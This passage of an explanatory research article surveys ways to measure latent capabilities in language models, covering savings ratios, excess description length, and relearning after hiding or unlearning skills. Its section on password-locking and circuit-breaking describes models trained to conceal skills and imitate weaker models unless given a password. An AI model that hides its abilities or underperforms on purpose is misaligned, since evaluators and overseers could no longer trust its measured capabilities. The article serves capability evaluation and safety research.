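| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.55 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
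| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |

Some of this is to be expected. The gap is largest for the fictional encyclopedia, whose biographies of people from an invented world were written by GPT-3.5 for the experiment. The gap may even be zero for the mathematics papers, which appeared after Pythia's pre-training data was collected but resemble papers that could be in it.

Barnett was surprised that the gap was small for the cat genome, since a model of human language should be of little help in predicting DNA. He thinks the model could find hardly any structure in the sequence, as the high value of $E$ suggests, so there was little to transfer. He compares the genome with random digits, which a model predicts as well as possible once it knows that they are random. Such data leaves little to learn, as does the task of always answering "yes".

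The Enron emails matter more for the savings test. They were in Pythia's pre-training data, yet their transfer gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, which were not in that data. Their gap is also about the same as the genome's, given the uncertainty in both estimates. The transfer gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has already seen the material.

The experiment took less than a millionth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B, but Barnett lacked the resources to vary the model's size as well. He suspects that larger models have smaller gaps.

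### What each formula implies for savings

Barnett's formula and the earlier law disagree about the shape of the savings curve. To see this, set the loss of a pre-trained model with $f$ units of fine-tuning data equal to the loss of a from-scratch model with $f'$ units:

$$(G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\, f^{-\beta} = (G + A)\, f'^{-\beta}$$

Barnett sets up this equation in an appendix, though his printed solution contains a slip. The savings ratio is

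$$S = \frac{f'}{f} = \left(\frac{G + A}{G + A\,p^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio doesn't depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, since $f$ doesn't appear on the right side of the equation. In the law for Python, by contrast, the ratio falls to less than a sixth of its previous value with every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data.

A third formula gives another shape, in which the ratio rises with the amount of fine-tuning data and eventually becomes infinite. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, trained image models with 2.5 million to 38 million parameters and fitted the loss as a sum of separate terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. In this sum, more pre-training lowers the loss by the same amount regardless of how much fine-tuning follows. A model with less pre-training can make up the difference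 with extra task data at first, but task data can remove only a limited amount of loss, so eventually no amount of it is enough.

Both formulas describe pre-trained models, and extrapolating them to models with no pre-training is risky. Barnett's constants for the fictional encyclopedia imply a loss of about 288 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for an untrained network, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats.

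Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, compared formulas of all these kinds in more than 450 runs. They gave language models a first stage of training on $D_1$ tokens of web text, then a second stage on $D_2$ tokens, either of code or mathematics or, after enlarging the model, of more web text. The sum of separate terms fitted worst. Barnett's formula did better, but the best fit was

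$$L = A \, D_1^{-\alpha_1} D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + E$$

The longer the first stage, the lower the loss at the start of the second, but the less each further token helps. Liew and Kato don't calculate a savings ratio. If their formula also holds for a model with no first stage, whose loss would be $A D^{-\alpha_2} + E$, the ratio is

$$S = D_1^{\alpha_1/\alpha_2} \, D_2^{-(\alpha_3/\alpha_2)\log D_1}$$

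This ratio falls as a power of the second-stage data, as the ratio for Python does, and it falls faster the longer the first stage was. It eventually drops below 1, which means that training from scratch overtakes reuse. Liew and Kato observed this in models enlarged from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters. The formula also implies that a model with a short first stage should eventually beat one with a long first stage, but they couldn't confirm this because the differences were too small to separate from noise.

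The best evidence favors a falling curve. Longpre and colleagues' crossover also supports this, because training from scratch could never catch up if the ratio stayed constant above 1 or kept rising.

### Effective data in other languages and in heart signals

The idea of effective data has applied to other settings better than the numbers in the original law have. *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes* (de Souza, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare human languages. They trained a model with 65 million parameters on English, Russian or Chinese, then fine-tuned it on 6 megabytes of another language. For most pairs, training on the first language was equivalent to 50 to 100 megabytes of data in the second, a savings ratio of roughly 9 to 18.

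The choice of first language made surprisingly little difference. For Arabic, English was worth 101 megabytes, Russian 99 and Chinese 91. Even for Spanish, Chinese was worth 50 megabytes, against 121 for English. De Souza and colleagues also found no sign that the transfer depended on stray text in the second language or on how similar the two languages were. They take this as evidence that much of what transfers is general knowledge, not specific to any one language. Some of the similarity may come from their method, which interpolates linearly between the dataset sizes they tried. Of their 27 values, 12 lie between 47 and 52 megabytes. Still, a model pretrained only on Chinese had a ratio of about 9 for Spanish, which would be hard to explain as a hidden command of Spanish.

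Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the same equation as Hernandez and colleagues to models that diagnose heart conditions from electrical recordings. Pre-training saved data on all six tasks they tried, but the exponents were very different from the original ones. On three tasks close to the pre-training task, the exponent for fine-tuning data was 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59. An exponent above 1 means that the multiplier rises with more fine-tuning data. On a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease, the exponent was 0.42, even though a small exponent was supposed to indicate that a task was close to the pre-training task. The exponent for model size was negative on every task, so pre-training saved more data for smaller models.

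These models learned from labeled diagnoses, a case that Hernandez and colleagues said their results might not cover. Li and colleagues fitted the exponents to points they picked at random from smoothed curves, so the exact values may not be reliable. But only a large error could turn 0.18 into 1.78 or change the sign of the effect of model size. An evaluator can't use the exponents for Python to predict savings on a different kind of task.

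### Laws for mixed training data

Several newer scaling laws describe models trained on different kinds of data at once. They can't confirm the exponents for fine-tuning, but they test whether it makes sense to express an amount of one kind of data as an equivalent amount of another.

Longpre and colleagues studied transfer between human languages in 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their scaling law predicts loss from the amount of data in the target language plus the data in other languages, weighted by how much each helps. It explained 98% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for a standard law that ignored the other languages. They also estimated transfer between 38 languages and found that one language can help another without getting much help in return. The main exception was related languages with the same script.

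Programming languages show a similar asymmetry. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that loss followed a power law in model size and data for each of seven languages, with different exponents. They compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another. Replacing the second pass through Java with C# lowered the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718. Python was the exception, since a second pass through it helped slightly more than adding any other language except Java. Hernandez and colleagues had likewise found that other programming languages helped only modestly with Python, worth about a factor of ten before fine-tuning.

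When one kind of data does harm, a simple sum can give a negative amount of effective data. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, avoid this by multiplying instead. For models that learn from text, images and audio, the effective data for one of the three is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D \times \exp\Big(\sum_k v_k h_k\Big)$$

where $D$ is the amount of fresh data of that kind, $h_k$ is the share of training data that comes from another kind $k$, and $v_k$ is positive if that kind helps and negative if it hurts. The full law also corrects for repeated data and for competition over the model's capacity. In 268 runs with up to 8.3 billion parameters, images interfered strongly with learning audio, while audio had almost no effect on text or images.

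Khandelwal and colleagues then used the law to predict nine losses in three new runs, and eight predictions were within 2.6% of the measured values. The ninth was for the text loss of a model that had trained only on text and then switched to mostly images and audio. That loss jumped and didn't settle. Of the nine cases, this one required an existing model to adapt to the most abrupt change of data.

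Repetition is a further difficulty because people usually fine-tune on small datasets for several passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares ways to predict the loss when a model is trained repeatedly on the same web text. Two formulas that convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text explained only 63% of the variation in loss. Adding a separate penalty for repetition raised this to at least 95%.

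An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring the comparison model's curve directly, without assuming any law for $D_T$. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) does this to compare training methods. It fits a curve of one reference method's loss against the amount of target data at a fixed model size, then uses the curve to estimate how much data the reference would need to match each of the other methods.

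## Measuring the cost of fine-tuning in bits

Effective data transferred counts every character of training data equally, although some examples teach a model far more than others. A model learns almost nothing from a correct answer to which it already assigns high probability, while one surprising answer can change how it handles every later question. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure in bits, excess description length, that accounts for this difference. They aim to use it to distinguish elicitation (fine-tuning that brings out a capability the model already had) from teaching (fine-tuning that gives it a new one).

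### Sending a model one label at a time

The measure comes from prequential coding, a data compression method that Donoway and colleagues explain with an example. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Both have the original model and know the exact training procedure, including the random seed. Alice has the training inputs and their labels, which are the correct answers, but Bob has only the inputs, such as tweets without mood labels.

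Alice could send Bob the new weights, but a large model has billions of them. She sends the labels instead:

1. Both copies of the model predict the first label.
2. Alice encodes the true label using that prediction, and Bob uses the same prediction to decode it.
3. Both train their copies on the labeled example, so the copies stay identical, and they move on to the next label.

With an efficient code, the number of bits needed to send a label equals the model's loss on it, so surprising labels take more bits than expected ones. Once Bob has all the labels, he can reproduce any further passes through the data without hearing from Alice again. He ends up with her exact model, and the total message length is the sum of the losses on the labels, each measured just before the model trained on that label.

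Part of this message has nothing to do with what the model learned. Some answers stay uncertain however good the model gets, and Alice pays for that uncertainty with every label. Donoway and colleagues estimate this part from the final model's average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$, and subtract it once for each of the $n$ labels:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

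Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$ before the model trains on it. The result is the excess description length, or EDL. A developer can calculate it from an ordinary training log and a test set.

Subtracting the final model's loss on new examples keeps memorization out of the total. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the message in a similar way but subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels. If the model has memorized those labels, that loss is near zero, and almost the whole message counts as a description of the model. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach, which is unknown in practice.

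### Two short runs

Suppose two models each train on six examples. The first has losses of 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and its final loss on new examples is 0.2 bits. The message is 3.5 bits long, and subtracting 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 bits gives an EDL of 2.3 bits.

The second model has losses of 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 bits and a final loss of 0.4. Its message is 8.6 bits long, and subtracting 2.4 bits leaves an EDL of 6.2 bits. Both models started with the same loss, but the second took in almost three times as much information and ended with a higher loss.

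The next table shows what the EDL would have been if each run had stopped earlier. It uses the loss on the next example as an estimate of the test loss at that point.

| Examples | First model, total | First model, per example | Second model, total | Second model, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
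| 5 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 1.03 |

The EDL per example falls from the start in the first run and rises in the second. Donoway and colleagues predict a fall for elicitation, because the first few examples show what the task is and the rest add little. They predict that teaching includes a phase in which the EDL per example rises. They also expect elicitation to take few bits in total for the improvement it brings, and teaching to take many.

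To compare models by EDL, an evaluator has to fix a target score, as in the savings test, because a model can have a low EDL if it has learned little. After three examples, the second model has an EDL of 1.4 bits, less than the first model's 2.3, because it hasn't learned much yet. A model that learned nothing would have an EDL of zero.

### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use simple hypothetical tasks to work out how EDL should behave. In one, the labels are random coin flips, so each label takes 1 bit to send and the final model still has a loss of 1 bit on each new example. After 100 examples, the EDL is 100 − 100 = 0, however long the model trained. Researchers can use this result as a check by shuffling the labels of a real dataset and seeing whether the EDL disappears.

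The check assumes that the model's predictions are already limited to the possible answers. A network with random weights might spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, so encoding the first "heads" would take about 15.6 bits. Training it to predict only "heads" or "tails" would lower its loss on new examples, so its EDL would be above zero even though the flips are unpredictable.

In another toy model, a single example can be enough. A learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain input, so the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the label is "yes", encoding it takes 3 bits and leaves only one possible rule, which determines the answer to every other input. Elicitation may work like this if pre-training has left the model with a short list of ways to respond. The model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a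 simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the user wants.

The information that two variables share can't exceed the entropy of either one, and a label's entropy is the average number of bits it carries. A yes-or-no label therefore gives the learner at most 1 bit about the rule on average. Donoway and colleagues claim too much when they write that a label can share more information with the rule than the label's own entropy. The "yes" carried 3 bits only because it was unlikely, and the more likely "no" would have carried 0.19 bits and ruled out only one of the eight rules.

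The rising curve for teaching comes from a task made up of $K$ separate concepts. The model learns a concept the first time it sees an example of it, and this lowers its loss on that concept by $\Delta$ bits. The examples arrive at random, so some concepts come up repeatedly before others appear at all. If there are many concepts and the dataset has $r = n/K$ examples of each on average, the expected EDL per example is approximately

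$$\Delta \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-r} - r\,e^{-r}}{r}$$

With 100 concepts of 1 bit each, this gives 0.05 bits per example for a dataset of 10 examples, 0.26 for 100, 0.30 for 179, 0.19 for 500 and 0.10 for 1,000. After 10 examples, the model can't answer most new questions, so the subtraction removes nearly the whole message. In the dataset of 1,000, most examples repeat something the model has already learned.

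The peak comes at about 1.79 examples per concept, when the model has seen roughly 83% of the concepts. Seeing all 100 concepts takes 519 examples on average, and by then the curve is well past its peak, although Donoway and colleagues describe the peak as coming near full coverage.

So an evaluator who tries only large datasets will see the EDL per example fall even when the model learned everything it knows about the task from fine-tuning. The problem is worse for a task with only one new concept, because the model learns everything from the first example. The EDL per example falls from then on and looks like elicitation at every dataset size.

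Learning the answer format can have a similar effect. If the correct output is "The answer is 12", a model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", so the EDL per example falls early on, even if the model can't yet do the arithmetic. The curve rises later as the model learns to calculate. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

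### Results on language models

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with real models, including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B (1 billion). The EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew in the elicitation cases, but rose at first in the teaching cases. It was close to zero when the labels were shuffled.

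*Bits That Count* uses the same measure on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance.

To label a case as elicitation, researchers first need some other reason to believe that the model already had the skill. The most useful experiment is therefore to teach the model the skill in advance. Donoway and colleagues did this with skills such as multiplication written with an operator. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the direction of the EDL curve reversed. This shows that what a model already knows can cause the elicitation pattern, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

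The same intervention also lowered the EDL per trained parameter by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This ratio matters when developers freeze a model's original weights and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter, of which LoRA is the most common kind. It measures how much each trained parameter has to contribute, and past a certain threshold the adapter does clearly worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching.

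The number of parameters an adapter needs is the total number of bits the task takes divided by the threshold, so a lower threshold doesn't mean that a smaller adapter is enough. An elicitation task that takes 100 bits would need 1,000 to 10,000 parameters at thresholds of 0.1 to 0.01 bits per parameter. A teaching task that takes 10,000 bits would need about 10,000 parameters at a threshold of 1. The 10- to 100-fold drop after pre-teaching is in the number of bits each parameter can usefully contribute, not in the number the task takes, so it isn't a savings ratio.

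It isn't clear why adapters reach their limit so early in elicitation. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize random tokens, so every bit they stored had to come from the training data. LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. The teaching threshold isn't far below this, but the elicitation threshold is 20 to 340 times lower. Part of the gap may come from details of particular training examples, which take up space in the adapter but don't count toward EDL. Donoway and colleagues say they have no theory that explains the thresholds.

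### Counting trained parameters

Some researchers measure the amount of fine-tuning by the number of parameters trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between pre-trained and fully fine-tuned models. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve described the values in between.

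A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. If changing so few numbers makes a model much better at a task, the frozen weights must be doing nearly all of the computation. But that doesn't show that they contained the capability, because frozen random weights can also do useful computation. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, researchers trained only the input and output embeddings (the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back) and left the inner layers at their random starting values. These networks learned several tasks, including arithmetic and memorization. Tan and colleagues also cite a finding that LoRA on frozen random networks recovers most of the accuracy of full training.

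Embedding layers have far more than 100 parameters, so these results don't explain away the NeurIPS study's findings. But they show why the study needs a control that trains the same number of parameters in an otherwise untrained network. Its abstract reports no such control. Both ends of the study's scale come from the same pre-trained model, so the percentages can't show how much an untrained network would have gained.

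The count also depends on which parameters the experimenter trains. In Tan and colleagues' small model, adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much information as equally large adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, the MLP adapters stored more than four times as much.

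The training method and model size also matter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than a kilobyte often performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only on large models and only with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and receives rewards. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance available to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The same data helped the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions only slightly, or made them worse.

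The smaller models' loss on held-out data improved even when their reasoning scores did not. An evaluator who calculated EDL from that loss could find that a model had learned useful information without getting better at solving problems. A low number of bits is therefore evidence of easy elicitation only if the task score has also reached the target.

### What else changes the number of bits

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and the data. Donoway and colleagues give the example of two runs that differ only in learning rate, with one using a tenth of the other's. The slower run has higher losses on most of its examples, so its message is longer. Slow early progress could also make the EDL per example rise, which would make elicitation look like teaching. Many training schedules could have this effect because they raise the learning rate gradually from near zero.

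Batch size can matter even more. Models normally train on several examples at once, so Alice has to send a batch of labels before either copy of the model improves. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this version of the code, which researchers use to save computation. If the two models in the six-example runs updated only after every three labels, the first three labels would take 2.0 bits each to send. If each update worked as well as three separate ones, the first model's EDL would rise from 2.3 to 5.4 bits and the second's from 6.2 to 7.8. The second model would then need only 1.4 times as much information as the first, instead of 2.7 times.

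Large batches therefore hide the cases that EDL is supposed to reveal. With a batch size of 32, the first 32 examples are all encoded at the model's initial loss, even if the model needs only one example to infer the task.

The total also depends on the coding method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares prequential coding with requential coding, in which a teacher model guides the training. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger. A claim that a capability took 500 bits to elicit therefore means little unless it names the coding method.

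Very small datasets also make the result noisy. In the first six-example run, 1.8 of the 2.3 bits came from the first label, so starting with a different example could have changed the total a lot. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much the result varies across datasets or orderings.

EDL also averages over all test examples, which can hide a rare skill. If fine-tuning saves 5 bits on 1% of questions and nothing on the others, the average saving is only 0.05 bits per question. An evaluator concerned about that skill should use a test set of questions that test it.

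The definition requires a correct label for every example, so it applies only to supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning there may be no label for Alice to send, and the model may learn different things from the same data. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some training records, then trained the same type of adapter with supervised learning and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets. GRPO stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for it. Even when both methods reached the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised training stored about three times as much information about its particular examples.

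### Adding a comparison model

EDL and the parameter count both measure the cost of fine-tuning one model, whereas the savings test compares that cost with another model's. Without a comparison, a low cost could mean that the model had a latent capability, could already do the task when asked, or learned very little. The model's scores before and after fine-tuning can help rule out the last two.

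The scores can't rule out that the task was simply easy. On a task like always answering "yes", a network with random weights would take in few bits, improve enormously and show a falling curve, so by all of Donoway and colleagues' signs it would seem to have had the capability all along. To rule this out, an evaluator can measure the EDL of a comparison model as well and divide:

$$S_{\text{bits}} = \frac{\text{EDL}_{new}}{\text{EDL}_{ft}}$$

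For the "yes" task, the ratio would be close to 1. If the two six-example runs came from a pre-trained model and a comparison model, the ratio would be at least 3.2. Dividing their totals gives 6.2/2.3, or 2.7, which is too low because the comparison model has only reached a loss of 0.4 and the target is 0.2. Putting 0.2 into its formula raises the total for its first six examples to 7.4 bits, which gives 7.4/2.3, or 3.2. The extra examples it would need to reach the target would add more bits.

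Using the same training procedure for both models would cancel some, but not all, of the errors in the bit count. Large batches increase the faster learner's bit count by a larger proportion, and a learning rate that suits a pre-trained model may not suit a randomly initialized one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did run untrained networks as a comparison, and they measured program length. Their programs can include training data compressed by prequential coding, so program length is closely related to the length of Alice's message. With Olmo3, a pre-trained 32-billion-parameter model, a program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, reached 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. None of the pre-trained models they tested scored above 29.6% without adaptation.

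They compared a smaller Olmo3 model, with 7 billion parameters, before and after pre-training. The best GSM8K score they reached was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from the pre-trained ones. This rules out the explanation that the math problems were easy to learn from the adaptation data alone. But the experiment gives no savings ratio at a useful target score, because the random network never came close to one.

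On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the random network scored 26.6% and the pre-trained one 68.5%. A network that had learned no language beforehand therefore achieved more than a third of the pre-trained model's score. An evaluator who looked only at the pre-trained model might have credited pre-training with the whole score.

A random network can also do badly for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. When Tan and colleagues put the same adapter on a random network and on one pre-trained on Wikipedia text, it stored 0.71 bits per parameter on the first and 2.80 on the second. The random network's output values were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. After they added a single trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pre-trained one.

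## Relearning capabilities that were deliberately hidden or removed

A savings ratio is easiest to judge when researchers know what the model once learned, so they can teach a model a skill and then hide or remove it. The savings test's result is correct if the model relearns the skill far faster than a comparison model that never had it. If the model still has the skill but relearns it slowly, the result is a false negative.

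### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills using what they call password-locking, which meant fine-tuning a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good programs with the password but wrote like Pythia-1B without it, so anyone who tested it without the password would have thought it could barely program.

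They then fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked math solutions, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. The answer to a four-way question carries at most 2 bits of information on average, so each example provides much less than a whole program does.

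Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and this usually worked even when each area had its own password. A few solved algebra problems are unlikely to have taught the model geometry, so this transfer is better evidence of elicitation than the small number of examples alone.

Fine-tuning did not always restore full performance. In a task that involved explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations never brought the model back to the level it reached with the password. Training on answers from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate did. Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, often left the locked models well below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning worked only if the locked model already got some answers right. It did badly on mathematics, where Pythia-1B,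 which the model imitated when locked, rarely found a correct solution. With poor demonstrations, $C_{ft}$ can therefore be infinite for a skill that the model has.

The amount of training needed to recover a skill also depends on how the skill was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the skill first and learned to hide it afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. Unlocking the skill in the second group took two to four times as much data. An evaluator would have measured a smaller saving for that group, although both groups had the same skill.

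Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, hid skills more thoroughly, using a method built on circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. Prompting could still bring out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering could not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked. Under the prompting-or-steering definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, that coding skill would count as absent, even though the researchers had put it there themselves. A test based on fine-tuning does better in this case.

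### A model with the same outputs and a different past

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a capability from a trained model rather than hide it. Researchers in this field already use a version of the savings test. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which is the time the unlearned model takes to return to near its original accuracy, divided by the time a model trained without the removed data takes to reach that same level. This is the inverse of the savings ratio. A value near 1 counts as effective unlearning, and a much lower value suggests that some of the information remains in the model.

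In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment of this kind, because they trained both the model and its comparison model themselves. They pre-trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They wanted to remove its ability in Korean and keep its ability in English. The comparison model had the same design but was trained on filtered data, which contained only the billion tokens of English.

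Lee and colleagues then put the bilingual model through an idealized form of unlearning. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to copy another's predictions. They trained the bilingual model to copy the filtered-data model on both English and Korean text until the two models' predicted probabilities were nearly identical. The bilingual model then predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never learned the language. They gave the same training to a second student, which started from random weights.

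Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. This was less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training data. They tried ten learning rates and compared each model's best result at each point in training.

| Model | Weights before copying | Predictions on Korean after copying | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered-data model | (not a student) | Poor | Slow |
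| Random student | Random | Nearly identical to the above | About as slow |
| Bilingual student | Pre-trained on English and Korean | Nearly identical to the above | Much faster |

The bilingual student was ahead at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues got the same result when they removed multiplication and division, but kept addition and subtraction, in 300-million-parameter models that had learned arithmetic. In that experiment, the filtered-data model got extra English text in place of the missing problems. Both models pre-trained for 1,000 steps, so the length of pre-training can't explain the gap.

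The two students had the same design, copied the same predictions on the same text and ended up behaving almost identically, but they started from different weights. Something in the bilingual model's weights must therefore have survived the copying and made Korean easier to learn, and testing the models' predictions on that text would not have revealed it.

Two models can give the same outputs even if only one of them has retained its ability to process Korean. For example, a network might have a part that processes Korean and a switch that multiplies this part's output by some number. If the switch is at 0, the Korean part has no effect, so the network behaves the same whether that part contains trained weights or random numbers. Fine-tuning only has to move the switch if the weights are trained, but it has to teach the network Korean if they are random.

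Training by gradient descent has a similar effect in real networks, although they have no such neat switch. It changes the weights only as much as is needed to change the outputs, and suppressing Korean takes a much smaller change than removing everything that supports it. The random student had no Korean ability to suppress, and it couldn't learn Korean from the predictions of the filtered-data model, which had no Korean ability either.

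The experiment doesn't identify what the bilingual student kept. It could have been Korean grammar, or only a useful way of representing Korean characters.

### Ordinary unlearning

Developers who want to remove a capability usually have no model trained on filtered data that they can copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three standard unlearning methods. One method trains the model to give equal probability to every possible answer to an unwanted question. In the arithmetic experiment, ten steps of this training reduced accuracy from 87% to about 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

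The unlearned models recovered quickly when retrained on the removed material. But when Lee and colleagues distilled an unlearned model into a student with random weights, the student relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered-data model. Distillation slowed relearning less when the unlearning itself had worked poorly, as with one method that left the arithmetic model scoring 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove.

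Removed knowledge can also come back through training on data that doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares two kinds of harmless fine-tuning data for models that have unlearned certain facts. Texts in the same format as the unlearned facts, but about other people or things, restored those facts, while texts about the same people or things in a different format did not. The model can't have learned the facts from texts that didn't contain them, which is strong evidence that they were still stored. This evidence doesn't depend on how fast the model learned.

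### Erasing part of the weights

Distilling into a student with random weights is expensive, because the student has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper method that erases only part of what the weights contain. They damage the unlearned model by mixing its weights with random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

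$N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model is removed. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the result is a completely random network. Distilling the undamaged model into the damaged one then repairs it. Distillation stops when the damaged model has recovered at least 95% of the performance on the skills to keep, or after one pass through the pre-training data.

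Erasing more of the old weights made the model relearn more slowly, but the repair took more computation. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the computation, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

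Erasing more of the old weights reduced the savings, as it should if fast relearning comes from something stored in those weights. This supports the savings test in a way that a single comparison can't.

The method worked less well on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that Lee and colleagues had not trained. In a test using a public benchmark of questions related to dangerous weapons, the model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score dropped by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015% of the size of its original training set.

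### Filtered pre-training in larger models

Small models trained on two languages may not be a good guide to how larger ones store specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtered pre-training on a more realistic scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, first removing documents about areas of biology with potential for misuse from the training data of some models.

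O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. By contrast, they report that others have consistently undone safeguards added after pre-training within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. They put the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold.

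This suggests a savings ratio above 10, counted in steps, for models that learned the material and then went through unlearning or a similar safeguard. The fine-tuning used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in pre-training. If the filtered models still hadn't caught up at the end, the true ratio could be much higher.

The filter was deliberately broad. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training, including many that weren't dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the filter probably also removed some harmless biology that would have helped the models learn the target material, which may explain part of the gap.

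The filtered models lacked specific knowledge but could still read and apply it when the prompt supplied it. Whether they had the capability therefore depends on whether the task lets them look things up.

### Slower than a model that never learned

In all of these experiments, a model that had once learned the skill relearned it faster than one that hadn't. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found that this isn't always so. They used several methods to make image-generating models stop producing one kind of image. A model that generated handwritten digits had to forget the digit 1, and one that generated faces had to forget male faces.

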